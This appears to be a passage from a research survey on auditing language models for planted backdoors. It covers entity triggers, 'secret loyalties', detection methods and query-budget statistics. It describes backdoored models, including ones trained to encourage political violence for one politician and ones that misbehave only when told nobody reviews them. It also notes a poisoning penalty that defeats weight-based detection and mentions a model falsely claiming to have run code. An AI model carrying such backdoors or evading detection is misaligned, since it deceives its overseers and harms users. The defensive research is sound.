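The test conditions favoured memorisation, because about half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, whereas Yan and colleagues poisoned only 1% of Alpaca's training data. A model that repeated its training data at random would produce the trigger about half the time, and the observed rates ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and payload. In the Phi-4-mini models, however, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, so the effect goes beyond chance.

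If a model repeated its examples at that rate, about five of 510 outputs would concern Joe Biden. The second step would probably discard them, since it keeps only the largest group. Counting names might work better. If a clean model mentions Biden once in 1,000 outputs, five or more mentions in 510 would occur by chance about once in 5,000 tries. A tester could then add every overrepresented name to the pool. This assumes that the model repeats its poisoned examples, but Haselhorst and colleagues found that only one of 512 such outputs from their Harry Potter model related to its backdoor.

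The scoring step is a bigger obstacle because it looks for one string, and ToxScreen's backdoor on Elon Musk has no such string. The attention pattern was fainter for insecure code because the code still has to fit the request. Hostile and fair answers about Musk both have to draw on his name, so the pattern may disappear. Hostile answers also vary from prompt to prompt, which weakens the entropy signal.

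Bullwinkel and colleagues say they focused on fixed triggers and did not study context-dependent ones. Microsoft, where they work, says their scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

### Searching for a direction instead of a string

A subject may have no single string, but it may well have a direction in the model's activations. andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, start from a known payload and look for a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations. They take ordinary prompts $x_i$, write the payload $y$ as the answer to each, and find the vector $\delta$ that makes those answers most likely:

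$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log P(y \mid x_i, \delta) \;+\; \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

Numbers can change gradually, so this search avoids the problem of swapping whole words. But a vector that works isn't yet a trigger. To interpret it, they use a sparse autoencoder, in which each concept has its own direction and a short automatic label. In their best version, the vector has to be a combination of these directions. If the columns of $D$ are the directions and $v$ says how much of each to use, the search becomes

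$$\min_{v}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log P(y \mid x_i, Dv) \;+\; \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

The penalty on $v$ pushes most of its entries to zero, which leaves a few concepts for the tester to read. Another method skips the optimisation and so needs less compute. It calculates the gradient of the loss for each prompt, averages the gradients, and lists the concepts whose directions best match the average.

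The test used three backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each gave a fixed reply to 91–96% of prompts on its trigger subject and to at most 1% of other prompts.

| Trigger | Fixed reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Won't answer because it doesn't like fruit | Fruit concepts at the top |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Snow and fruit don't mix | Both concepts among the top three |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | Don't use pseudoscience | Trigger identified in a blind test |

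The second model had a two-part trigger, and the gradient method at first found only one part, snow. Once the prompts were about snow, it also found the other part, fruit, so the tester could find one condition at a time without trying every pair.

In the blind test, Hua trained the astrology model and gave Andrew Qin only the fixed reply. The search returned concepts including astrological signs, divine guidance, email and the word "usher". Qin wrote prompts that combined them in different ways and worked out the trigger from those that produced the reply. Hua says going from the labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

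These replies reveal a lot about their triggers because each reply is related to its trigger. The fruit search still worked when the target was just "I won't answer". But a reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the model had learned to finish that sentence with a remark about fruit, so the fruit concepts might come from the reply rather than the trigger.

The methods failed on harder cases. One model had trained on invented documents claiming that bananas are dangerous for people with peanut allergies. Starting from a warning about bananas, the search found vectors that produced the warning, but their labels had nothing to do with peanuts. In another test, the unmodified Llama model had to name two moons, with "Phobos and Deimos" as the target answer. The search again produced the answer, but without any recognisable link to Mars. The gradient method listed a concept about Martian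 minerals at one of three layers, along with nine others on subjects such as biblical characters and clothing.

#### A working prompt with the wrong concept

Hua describes a further experiment only in a reply to a comment. When a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi, the model gave odd, vague advice, such as comparing the user's situation to a podcast at half speed. Qin found prompts that produced this advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The team largely discounted the experiment because the training hadn't gone as planned.

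One possible explanation is that the model learned a broader trigger than Hua intended, such as any complaint about work. In that case, Qin's description was incomplete rather than wrong. A tester would have correctly concluded that the model had a backdoor, but would have named people in finance as the attacker's target when the real target was people with bad wifi. Testers who find a prompt that works therefore need to test neighbouring subjects too, as with the ToxScreen model that responded to Trump and Obama as well as Biden.

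For entity triggers, the method looks most promising when the payload can be written without mentioning the entity, as with a refusal or a particular flaw in code. If the payload is hostility to a person, the target answer has to name that person or be so general that any gloomy concept will produce it.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares its weights with those of related models and never runs it. If $\Delta W$ is the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, and $x_l[k]$ is the typical input that token $k$ produces at layer $l$ of the base model, then

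$$\sigma_l(k) = \operatorname{average}_{W} \lVert \Delta W\, x_l[k] \rVert$$

measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's handling of that token. The raw values are almost useless, because any fine-tuning changes some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 between their values. Khilar therefore takes several clean fine-tunes of the same base model, works out the mean and standard deviation for every token, and ranks the suspect's tokens by how far they exceed the mean.

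For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models with roughly 360 million parameters each. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the trigger phrases for eight of the backdoored models. Khilar also trained the models to answer honestly after lookalike phrases, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes would have failed.

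An attacker who knows the formula can defeat it. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's score during poisoning, the method failed on both triggers at every penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model, so a longer candidate list would have included it, but nobody has measured how many false alarms that list would produce.

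Khilar tested only fixed phrases added before or after a question. A planted opinion about Musk might raise the scores of "Musk", "Tesla" and "SpaceX" together, and finding all three near the top would be a strong clue. But harmless fine-tuning on car reviews could also raise the score of "Tesla", so the tester would still have to probe each name.

### What each method requires

| Method | Knowledge of the payload | Access | Training | Result |
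|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill crawler | That it is refusal | Chat with prefilling | None | Topics |
| Reinforcement learning on guesses | Enough to recognise it | Weights | Retrains the suspect model | A string |
| Leaked training data | None for the leak; a suitable check at the end | Weights and attention | None | A string |
| Steering vectors | Its likely wording | Weights, gradients and a sparse autoencoder | Fits vectors only | Concepts |
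| Weight comparison | None | Weights of the suspect, its base model and clean fine-tunes | Clean fine-tunes, if none exist | One token |

Hughes and colleagues assume a tester who has only the model's weights and knowledge of the payload. That tester could use any of these methods except the weight comparison, though steering vectors would also require a sparse autoencoder that fits the model. A tester with only black-box access could use only the crawler, and only if the interface allows prefilling.

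The crawler and the steering search return subjects, which a tester needs to find an entity trigger, but the crawler covers only refusals and the steering search has succeeded only on fixed replies. For a slanted opinion, the leaked text is probably the easiest place to start, because 510 short outputs take little work compared with a sweep of thousands of names. A tester who finds no suspicious names there should still run the sweep, since a model can have a backdoor without repeating the training examples that created it.

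## If the tester guesses the right entity, can the hidden behaviour be shown?

A tester can put the right name in every prompt and still not trigger the hidden behaviour, because the backdoor may also require another condition. Lamerton and Roger built models with such a backdoor and measured how much an auditor has to know to expose it. The models encourage users to commit political violence, sabotage or terrorism, but only when a user already holds extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret loyalty. They don't name the politician in the paper, but they identified him in an earlier write-up as Emmanuel Macron, the French president.

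### Training a loyalty that stays hidden

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 60,237 invented conversations of three kinds:

- The user is extreme and wants to help Macron, and the assistant encourages action.
- The conversation looks similar but lacks the activation condition, and the assistant refuses.
- The user is extreme but supports a different politician, and the assistant refuses.

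About 65% of the conversations were of the first kind. The training also penalised the model for departing from the original model's answers to ordinary chat messages, so its everyday behaviour barely changed. To measure how often the model showed the loyalty, Lamerton and Roger used new conversations written by a language model that had not written any of the training data.

| Model | Fires: Macron, condition present | Behaves normally: Macron, condition absent | Behaves normally: another politician, condition present |
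|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7B, trained without refusals | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

The model in the last row was trained only on the first kind of conversation, and it learned a much cruder rule. It encouraged 39% of extreme users who wanted to act against Macron. It also encouraged supporters of other politicians, mostly those who resembled him. Conversations about one such politician triggered the behaviour in 9 of 17 cases, while conversations about another triggered it in none of 11. A tester who tried the wrong politician could still have caught this model, but would almost never have caught the other three.

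That precision takes a lot of training data. With the same setup, a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply reached a 100% firing rate with under 900 examples, while the loyalty needed all 60,000 to reach about 70%. The poisoned data is also easy to recognise. When it made up 12.5% of a larger training set, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning 100 random conversations were, and five of the seven with the top rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three top-rated conversations was poisoned, which would still be enough to start an investigation. A tester who has the training data should therefore read it before auditing the model.

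### What auditors found at each level of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they ran 150 fixed tests per model, using five techniques with ten prompts each and three responses per prompt. The techniques were direct questions about the loyalty, prefilled answers, a prefilled private scratchpad, text completion without the chat format, and letting the model write the user's messages.

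| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 (ceiling) | Both the politician and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the condition did not help unless the tester also knew which politician to name, and even the politician's name helped only a little. The untrained models produced no hits at any level.

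These tests mostly measure whether the model confesses, not whether it misbehaves when given the chance. The scoring was also strict, since a confession counted only if it included the politician, the condition and the behaviour. A model that admitted only to favouring Macron counted as a miss, though a real auditor would have followed that up. Lamerton and Roger had good reason to be strict, because models questioned this way often invent loyalties they don't have. But the zeros at levels 1 to 3 don't prove that the answers contained no clues.

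Petri, the automated auditor that improvises whole conversations, is a better test of behaviour. Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times per model at each level and read the transcripts. The loyal behaviour never appeared at levels 1 to 3, and at level 4 Petri's scores for trained and untrained models were still similar. At the ceiling, they instructed Petri to play angry, disillusioned supporters of Macron who would take extreme action for him. The behaviour appeared in 40% of audits of the 1.5B and 32B models and 50% of audits of the 7B model.

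However, the untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking output in 14 of its 20 ceiling audits, compared with 8 of 20 for the trained version. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Lamerton and Roger explain that the payload consists of helping with what the user asks, which weak models often do anyway. The refusals in the training data may even have made the small model safer.

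Three more 7B models were trained on the loyalty conversations diluted with ordinary chat. Their hidden behaviour appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the held-out conversations. In ceiling audits with Petri, where the auditor had the right politician and condition, it appeared 3 times in 20 for one model and never for the other two, presumably because Petri's conversations didn't resemble the training data closely enough.

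### Testing the right name without the condition

A sweep that puts politicians' names into ordinary questions would probably miss these models. The 7B model fired in 1.5% of conversations about Macron that lacked the condition. At that rate, five responses about Macron have a 7% chance of including the payload, and a tester would need about 200 for a 95% chance. Those conversations were designed to come close to meeting the condition, so plain questions about Macron's policies would probably trigger the payload even less often. With the condition present, the firing rate was 69.5%, so five responses would almost always include the payload.

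A clean result from an entity sweep is therefore evidence against broad triggers on the tested names, but only weak evidence against narrow ones. To test for narrow triggers, the tester has to guess at the condition when writing the frames, for instance by writing some in the voice of an extremist, an employee of the entity or a government official. Lamerton and Roger suggest auditing every combination of plausible politicians and conditions. With 100 politicians, 10 conditions and 20 Petri audits per combination, this would take 20,000 conversations. They call a brute-force search prohibitive and recommend starting with the combinations that fit a realistic threat.

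All the Petri figures come from small samples. If the behaviour appears in 10 of 20 audits, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and if it appears in none of the 20, the true rate could still be as high as about 16%.

### Is it a planted trigger or an ordinary bias?

If the sweep finds a name that gets unusually hostile or favourable answers, the tester needs to rule out ordinary bias before calling the name a trigger. This requires testing matched entities, new framings and, if possible, a reference model.

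Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed tests on their 7B model at the ceiling level, replacing Macron with each of four matched politicians. The tests detected a loyalty to Macron in 18% of 50 responses and a loyalty to each of the others in 4% to 8%. The confidence intervals overlap, so Macron doesn't clearly stand out from the closest alternative. Pooling the four others gives stronger evidence, since a result as high as Macron's would occur at most about 2% of the time if the name made no difference. Petri also separated Macron from the others on three of its four relevant scores at the ceiling. It didn't at level 4, where the loyalty hardly ever fired, since swapping names can confirm a trigger only if the prompts already set it off.

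If a match is too different from the suspected entity, the model may treat it differently for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, but a match that is too similar may also trigger the backdoor. In ToxScreen, a backdoor planted on Joe Biden also fired on Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so a tester who used those two as matches would have found almost no difference and concluded that the model had no backdoor. It is safer to use several matches that are progressively less similar to the suspected entity, such as another US president, a European head of government and a well-known judge.

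New answers to the same prompts reveal only which names stood out by chance. New framings are needed to reveal which names stood out because of the framing rather than a backdoor. For example, a question about safety records may draw unusual answers about an aircraft maker that has had crashes.

#### The double difference

A reference model makes it possible to subtract the bias that models have anyway. Let $S_e$ be the rate of the suspected payload when the suspect model discusses the entity, and $S_m$ its average rate for the matched entities. $R_e$ and $R_m$ are the same rates for the reference model. The double difference is

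$$D = (S_e - S_m) - (R_e - R_m)$$

As an invented example, suppose 60% of the suspect's answers about a senator are negative, compared with 20% of its answers about similar senators. That is a gap of 40 points. The reference model is negative about the same senator in 35% of answers and about the others in 20%, so 15 points of the gap could be ordinary bias, perhaps because the senator gets bad press:

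$$D = (60 - 20) - (35 - 20) = 25 \text{ points}$$

Each of the four rates has its own sampling error, so the result is noisier than a simple comparison. If each rate $p$ comes from $n$ independent responses, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}(D) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where the sum covers all four rates. With 50 responses each, this is 12.5 points, and the 25-point result is only just distinguishable from zero. With 200 each it falls to 6.3 points.

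The 1.5B loyalty model shows why both subtractions matter. It misbehaved 40% of the time at the ceiling, but its untrained version misbehaved 70% of the time, so comparing the two on Macron alone would suggest that training had removed a problem. Suppose the untrained model was just as willing to help extremists who support other politicians, while the trained one refused them 99% of the time, as it did in the held-out conversations. The double difference would then be $(40 - 1) - (70 - 70) = 39$ points. This is a guess at the result of the full comparison, because Lamerton and Roger didn't run those swaps on the 1.5B models.

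The method can miss a backdoor or suggest one that isn't there. If clean models already produce the payload most of the time, as with praise for Joe Biden, a backdoor can't increase it much. A reference model trained on the same poisoned web pages could have the same backdoor, and the subtraction would then hide it. A reference model from another developer may have different opinions, which can create a double difference without a backdoor.

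Even a large and reliable double difference doesn't prove intent. DeepSeek-R1's weaker code for some groups was probably a side effect of its training. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, describes a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Matched controls could confirm that the model gives this person special treatment, but they couldn't show whether anyone planned it.

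*LoyalLens*, a small hackathon project with fictional principals (the people or organisations a model is loyal to), compares loyal models with controls that are about as close as a tester could hope for. The loyal and control models were trained on the same data except for about 120 tokens in the answers, so any consistent difference between them must come from the loyalty. The project scores decisions with a double difference and checks the result with permutation tests, which shuffle the labels to see how often chance alone gives a result as large. The models' activations also separated the loyal model from the control perfectly, even on unrelated prompts. But the direction that separated them for one principal didn't work for another, and a real tester will almost never have a control this close.

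### Without a trusted reference

Without a reference model, the tester has only $S_e - S_m$, which mixes any planted slant with ordinary bias. This difference is enough when clean models never produce the payload, as with a particular marker line in code. For slanted opinions, the tester can use several models from different developers as rough references. No single model has to be trustworthy, because an attacker is unlikely to have planted the same slant in all of them, though widely copied poisoned data could affect more than one.

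A tester who suspects an activation condition can measure a double difference within the suspect model, comparing how much the condition changes answers about the entity with how much it changes answers about matched entities. For the 7B loyalty model, the condition was an extremist in the conversation. It raised the firing rate for Macron by 68 points, from 1.5% to 69.5%, while the rate for other politicians was 0% even with the condition present. This pattern is much harder to explain as ordinary bias against a politician, which would usually appear with or without the extremist.

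Limited-parameter fine-tuning, the method of Kane and colleagues, is another substitute, for testers who know the payload and can train the model. They train a copy of the suspect on a few hundred blatant examples of the payload, without the trigger, while allowing only a small random share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up more easily. If $e_p$ is the payload score after training a share $p$ of the parameters and $e_1$ the score after training all of them, they compare

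$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

across models or, if there is no clean model, across behaviours. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they compared the false claims to have run code, which the *WeirdChat* search had found, with angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which it had not. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two.

Kane and colleagues also built five models that misbehave only when told that nobody reviews their answers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from clean controls, but fine-tuning a limited share of their parameters could in all five cases. Without the controls, comparing how readily a model learned different behaviours identified the hidden one in four of the five. The exception was laziness, which every model was slow to learn. The tester has to train the right share of parameters, because a model learns nothing if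 the share is too small, and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large.

If the trigger is an entity and the payload is a slanted answer, the training examples would have to be hostile to a particular entity. A tester could train a separate copy of the model on hostile answers about each suspect name and see which copy learns fastest. Kane and colleagues didn't try this, and it would take a lot of compute for more than a short list of names.

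### Does the tester have to know the payload?

In a post about ToxScreen, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defending against a good backdoor is impossible unless the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. By a good backdoor they mean one that leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since otherwise nobody would deploy the model. They give two reasons:

- Models contain a nearly endless supply of harmless conditional behaviours. If a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor. A detector that looks for any such rule will raise far too many false alarms.
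- A good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for has nothing to find.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a model with a hidden assumption that its user is a woman. Two methods that compared its answers with the original model's missed the assumption and reported only that the answers had become shorter and less detailed. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. It suggests that such backdoors may work through the components the model normally uses, in which case detectors that look for unusual activations could miss them.

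Khilar recounts a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build certain simple networks so that no efficient test of the weights reveals the backdoor. Later work covers some deeper networks and testers with unlimited computing power. These proofs apply to attackers who construct the weights directly. For attackers who only poison the training data, Khilar cites Kaneko's counterargument that if ordinary training can install a trigger, a tester with the weights can reconstruct it. Knowing the payload wouldn't get around the proofs, so they are an argument against guarantees of any kind rather than for Hughes and colleagues' position.

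The strongest counterevidence comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which looks for triggers in leaked training data and caught most of their backdoored models. They also ran ICLScan, a rival method that, unlike theirs, has to be given the payload. Even with the exact payload, ICLScan caught between none and two-thirds of the backdoored models in each of four families, whereas their scanner caught between two-thirds and all of them. Knowing the payload evidently doesn't make up for a weaker method. But their scanner's last step still uses a separate check for each type of payload, and they tested it only on fixed phrases.

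AuditBench is closer to the case of an unknown slant. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't tell their investigator which behaviour to look for, yet it found the right one in many runs. That result is hard to reconcile with the word "impossible", although they didn't measure false alarms on clean models.

Several other methods use comparisons to locate the problem. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a fine-tuned model and its base model give to every possible next token, then lists the tokens whose probabilities changed most. It found hidden objectives even from text unrelated to them. Anthropic has extended this kind of comparison to models with different architectures. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) flags individual inputs that the model handles abnormally. Its tests included a trigger that required the model to infer the user's job from context.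 Someone must still supply an input that contains the trigger, so the method would complement a sweep of names but couldn't replace one.

The two reasons Hughes and colleagues give depend on what else the tester has. The first is much weaker if the tester has a reference model, because both models will follow the harmless rule and answer in Spanish, so the rule won't show up as a difference between them. Hughes and colleagues assume there is no trusted reference, so the first reason holds under their assumptions. The second holds for written answers but not always for activations, since activation-matched fine-tuning has found traces of some backdoors on prompts that didn't trigger them.

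The tester may also be unable to know what the payload is. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* considers models that continuously serve someone's interests, using their own judgement about what would help. Such a model might slant an answer in one conversation and weaken a piece of code in another, so even the attacker couldn't list the payloads in advance.

A tester with only a rough idea of what an attacker might want can check for a list of likely payloads, such as hostility, praise, refusal and insecure code. But each added check increases the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of clean models will together flag almost 10% of them, so each check needs a stricter threshold than it would on its own.

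## How much can a fixed number of queries cover?

Suppose a tester can afford 30,000 responses and the payload is unmistakable, such as a marker line of code that no clean model would write. The search succeeds if the trigger is among the tested entities and at least one probe of it shows the payload:

$$P(\text{detection}) = W \times \left[1 - (1-p)^n\right]$$

The prior weight $W$ is the tester's estimate of the chance that the trigger is one of the tested entities. Each entity gets $n$ independent probes, and each probe of the trigger entity has a chance $p$ of showing the payload.

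If $p$ is 0.7, two probes per entity detect the trigger 91% of the time, and the budget covers 15,000 entities. If $p$ is 0.05, a 95% chance of detection takes 59 probes per entity, and the budget covers only 508.

| $p$ | Probes for at least a 95% chance | Entities covered by 30,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6,000 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 2,142 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 508 |
| 0.015 | 199 | 150 |

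The effect of the shorter list depends on $W$. If the weights of a million entities follow Zipf's law, testing the 15,000 most popular entities with two probes each gives a 64% chance of detection, and testing the top 508 with 59 probes each still gives 45%. If the attacker is equally likely to choose any of the million, these chances fall to 1.4% and 0.05%.

The formula gives every tested entity the same number of probes, which isn't quite the best plan. One more probe of entity $i$, after $n_i$ probes without a hit, adds

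$$w_i\, p\,(1-p)^{n_i}$$

to the chance of detection, where $w_i$ is the entity's weight. With equal weights, the tester should therefore go through the whole pool once before repeating anything. With Zipf weights, the best plan is to probe about $p$ times as many entities as there are queries, and to repeat the popular ones. For $p = 0.7$, that means 21,000 entities at least once, the top 6,300 at least twice and the top 1,890 at least three times. The chance of detection rises from 64% to about 70%, so a tester who finds this too complicated doesn't lose much.

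### How unsuitable framings lower p

Published firing rates are usually higher than $p$, because researchers measure them on prompts that suit the backdoor. ToxScreen's backdoor on Elon Musk fired 55% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but Hughes and colleagues counted only answers that discussed Musk. In a search, an answer that never mentions him still uses up a query. If only half the frames lead to an answer about the entity, the weakest of these backdoors has a $p$ of 0.275 instead of 0.55, and the tester needs ten probes per entity instead of four.

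A backdoor with an activation condition is far harder to detect. Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a secret loyalty, and its backdoor fired 69.5% of the time when the conversation met the condition but only 1.5% of the time when the conversation named the right politician without meeting it. The table shows what happens if some of the tester's frames meet the condition by luck or good guessing.

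| Frames that meet the condition | $p$ | Probes for a 95% chance | Entities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.695 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.083 | 35 | 857 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.029 | 104 | 288 |
| None | 0.015 | 199 | 150 |

The last row is probably optimistic, since the conversations behind the 1.5% came close to meeting the condition.

These numbers apply when each probe uses a freshly drawn frame. If the tester sends one frame 35 times and that frame lacks the condition, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 41%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the general point that several answers to one question aren't independent draws.

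### Payloads that only shift a rate

A slant or a weakness in code may also appear in a clean model, only less often. One bad answer then proves nothing, and the tester has to compare rates. To tell a rate $p_1$ from a rate $p_2$ with two equal groups of responses, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

responses. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (known as 80% power), $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84.

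CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses with no added phrase and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Putting those rates into the formula gives about 410 responses per group. But CrowdStrike compared 121 configurations, and each comparison can produce a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by 121, which raises $z_{\alpha/2}$ to 3.53 and the requirement to about 1,000 responses per group.

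CrowdStrike collected 250. If the true rates are 19% and 27.2%, a study of that size would detect the difference 59% of the time without the correction and 9% with it. Even if none of the phrases had any effect, we would still expect the highest observed rate among 120 configurations to be around 25%.

A larger baseline would have helped every comparison, because all configurations are compared with the same one. A standard rule is to make the baseline group √k times as large as each of the others, where k is the number of comparisons. Here √k is about 11. With 2,750 baseline responses, 250 per configuration would have been just enough for 80% power without the correction, and about 600 with it. The extra baseline responses would have added only 8% to the total.

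#### Pairing by task

The formula also treats the 250 responses as independent, but they came from 50 coding tasks with five responses each. Secure code is harder to write for some tasks than others, so five responses to one task carry less information than responses to five different tasks. The effect can be large. In Miller's example of a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

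CrowdStrike used the same 50 tasks in every configuration, which allows a better comparison. The tester takes the difference between the two configurations for each task and averages the 50 differences. A task that is hard in both configurations then drops out. The variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\text{Var}(x_A) + \text{Var}(x_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B) + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right]$$

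where $T$ is the number of tasks, $K$ the number of responses per task, $x_A$ and $x_B$ a task's true rates in the two configurations, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ the average variances of repeated answers to a single task.

CrowdStrike's report doesn't give results by task, so the next table assumes that half of the variation comes from differences between tasks.

| Comparison | Responses per group for 80% power, uncorrected |
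|---|---|
| All responses treated as independent | 410 |
| Different tasks in each group | 1,230 |
| Same tasks, rates perfectly correlated | 205 |
| Same tasks, correlation of 0.8 | 410 |
| Same tasks, correlation of 0.5 | 720 |

Pairing saves the most queries when a trigger makes every task slightly worse. If the trigger ruins only database code, the correlation falls and most of the saving disappears. The tester should then look at each category of task separately, which requires more comparisons.

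Extra responses to the same task soon add little. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, collecting two responses per task instead of one cuts the variance by a third, collecting six cuts it by five ninths, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. After four or five responses per task, a tester gains more by writing new tasks. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test. A payload that fires in 40% of responses at the normal temperature might never appear at a lower one.

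Testers seem to often get these calculations wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40% to 60% too small, and Wang's finding that paired analysis can be several times more powerful.

### False alarms across many subjects

With a budget of 30,000 queries, a tester looking for a rise from 19% to 27.2% can test only about 35 groups, including the baseline, after correcting for that number of comparisons. For an unmistakable payload with $p = 0.7$, the same budget covers 15,000 entities. Going from 121 comparisons to 12,100 raises the requirement only from about 1,000 responses per group to about 1,550, so the correction isn't the main reason for the gap. The larger search exceeds the budget mainly because it has 100 times as many groups.

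Large differences in rates take far fewer queries to find, but false alarms still accumulate. Flagging an entity after three negative answers out of five catches Yan and colleagues' backdoor on OpenAI 86% of the time, but it also flags about one clean entity in 500. Applied to 6,000 entities, this rule would produce about 12 false alarms. Even if the sweep included a trigger, a flagged entity would have only about a 7% chance of being it.

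The real number of false alarms is likely to be higher, since clean models aren't equally negative about everyone. The same thing happened with tokens in ToxScreen, where the median random token made one Llama 3.1 8B model comply with 53% of harmful requests. Flagging every candidate above 50% would have produced at least 12,000 suspects. Hughes and colleagues ranked the candidates instead of applying a fixed threshold, so the planted trigger, at 97%, was still easy to pick out.

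### Two-stage screening

The usual remedy is to screen each candidate with a few queries and then retest any that stand out. Suppose a clean model shows the payload in 1% of responses and the backdoor has a $p$ of 0.7.

1. The tester probes 13,500 entities twice each, for 27,000 responses, and flags any entity that shows the payload at least once. About 270 clean entities get flagged by accident.
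2. Each flagged entity gets ten fresh probes, for about 2,700 more responses. The tester keeps those that show the payload at least four times.

A real trigger passes both stages 90% of the time, and the chance that at least one clean entity passes both is below 0.1%. Confirmation uses only a tenth of the query budget. The second stage needs new responses because the first set was used to flag these entities as suspicious.

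The plan depends on the payload being common with the trigger and rare without it. If the payload appears in only 5% of responses to the trigger ($p = 0.05$), two probes miss the trigger 90% of the time, and the second stage cannot recover it. If a clean model answers negatively about politicians' records a third of the time, the first stage flags more than half the pool.

### Successive halving

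Successive halving extends screening to many rounds. The tester spends the same number of queries in each round and then drops the lower-scoring half of the candidates, so each survivor gets twice as many probes in the next round. With 1,024 entities and 3,000 queries per round, each entity gets about three probes in the first round and each survivor gets about six in the second. After ten rounds, one entity is left.

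*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a similar way to save queries for a different problem, identifying which known model a suspect model was derived from. A tester can stop querying candidates that are clearly dissimilar and use the remaining queries on the close ones. The paper doesn't calculate how many queries this saves.

If the trigger produces the payload with probability $p = 0.7$ and clean models never produce it, three probes in the first round will nearly always keep the trigger in the search. If the trigger only raises the payload's rate from 19% to 27.2%, the first round drops the right entity 36% of the time, and the entity survives two rounds about 43% of the time. With fresh probes in every round, the search ends on the right entity about one time in five.

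That is still far better than giving all 1,024 entities 29 probes each and picking the highest, which would succeed about 3% of the time.

### Several entities in one prompt

A tester could also put many names into one prompt. The idea comes from Robert Dorfman, who proposed in 1943 that the US army mix blood samples from many soldiers and run one syphilis test on the mixture (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, 2019). A negative result clears all of those soldiers.

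If exactly one of 1,024 entities is a trigger, ten pooled queries can find it. The tester first asks about 512 entities in one query. If the payload appears, the trigger is among those 512; if not, it is among the rest. Each further query halves the number of remaining candidates. A tester who doesn't know whether there is a trigger starts with one extra query containing all 1,024. Dorfman's simpler plan takes only two rounds but 64 queries in total. The tester queries 32 pools of 32 names, then each name in the positive pool separately.

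Pooling would still work if the only problem were that the backdoor sometimes failed to fire. If it fires with probability $p = 0.7$ when the trigger is present, and there are no false alarms, testing each of the 11 pools five times takes 55 queries and finds the trigger at least 97% of the time. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) develops more efficient ways to halve the set of candidates when test results can be wrong.

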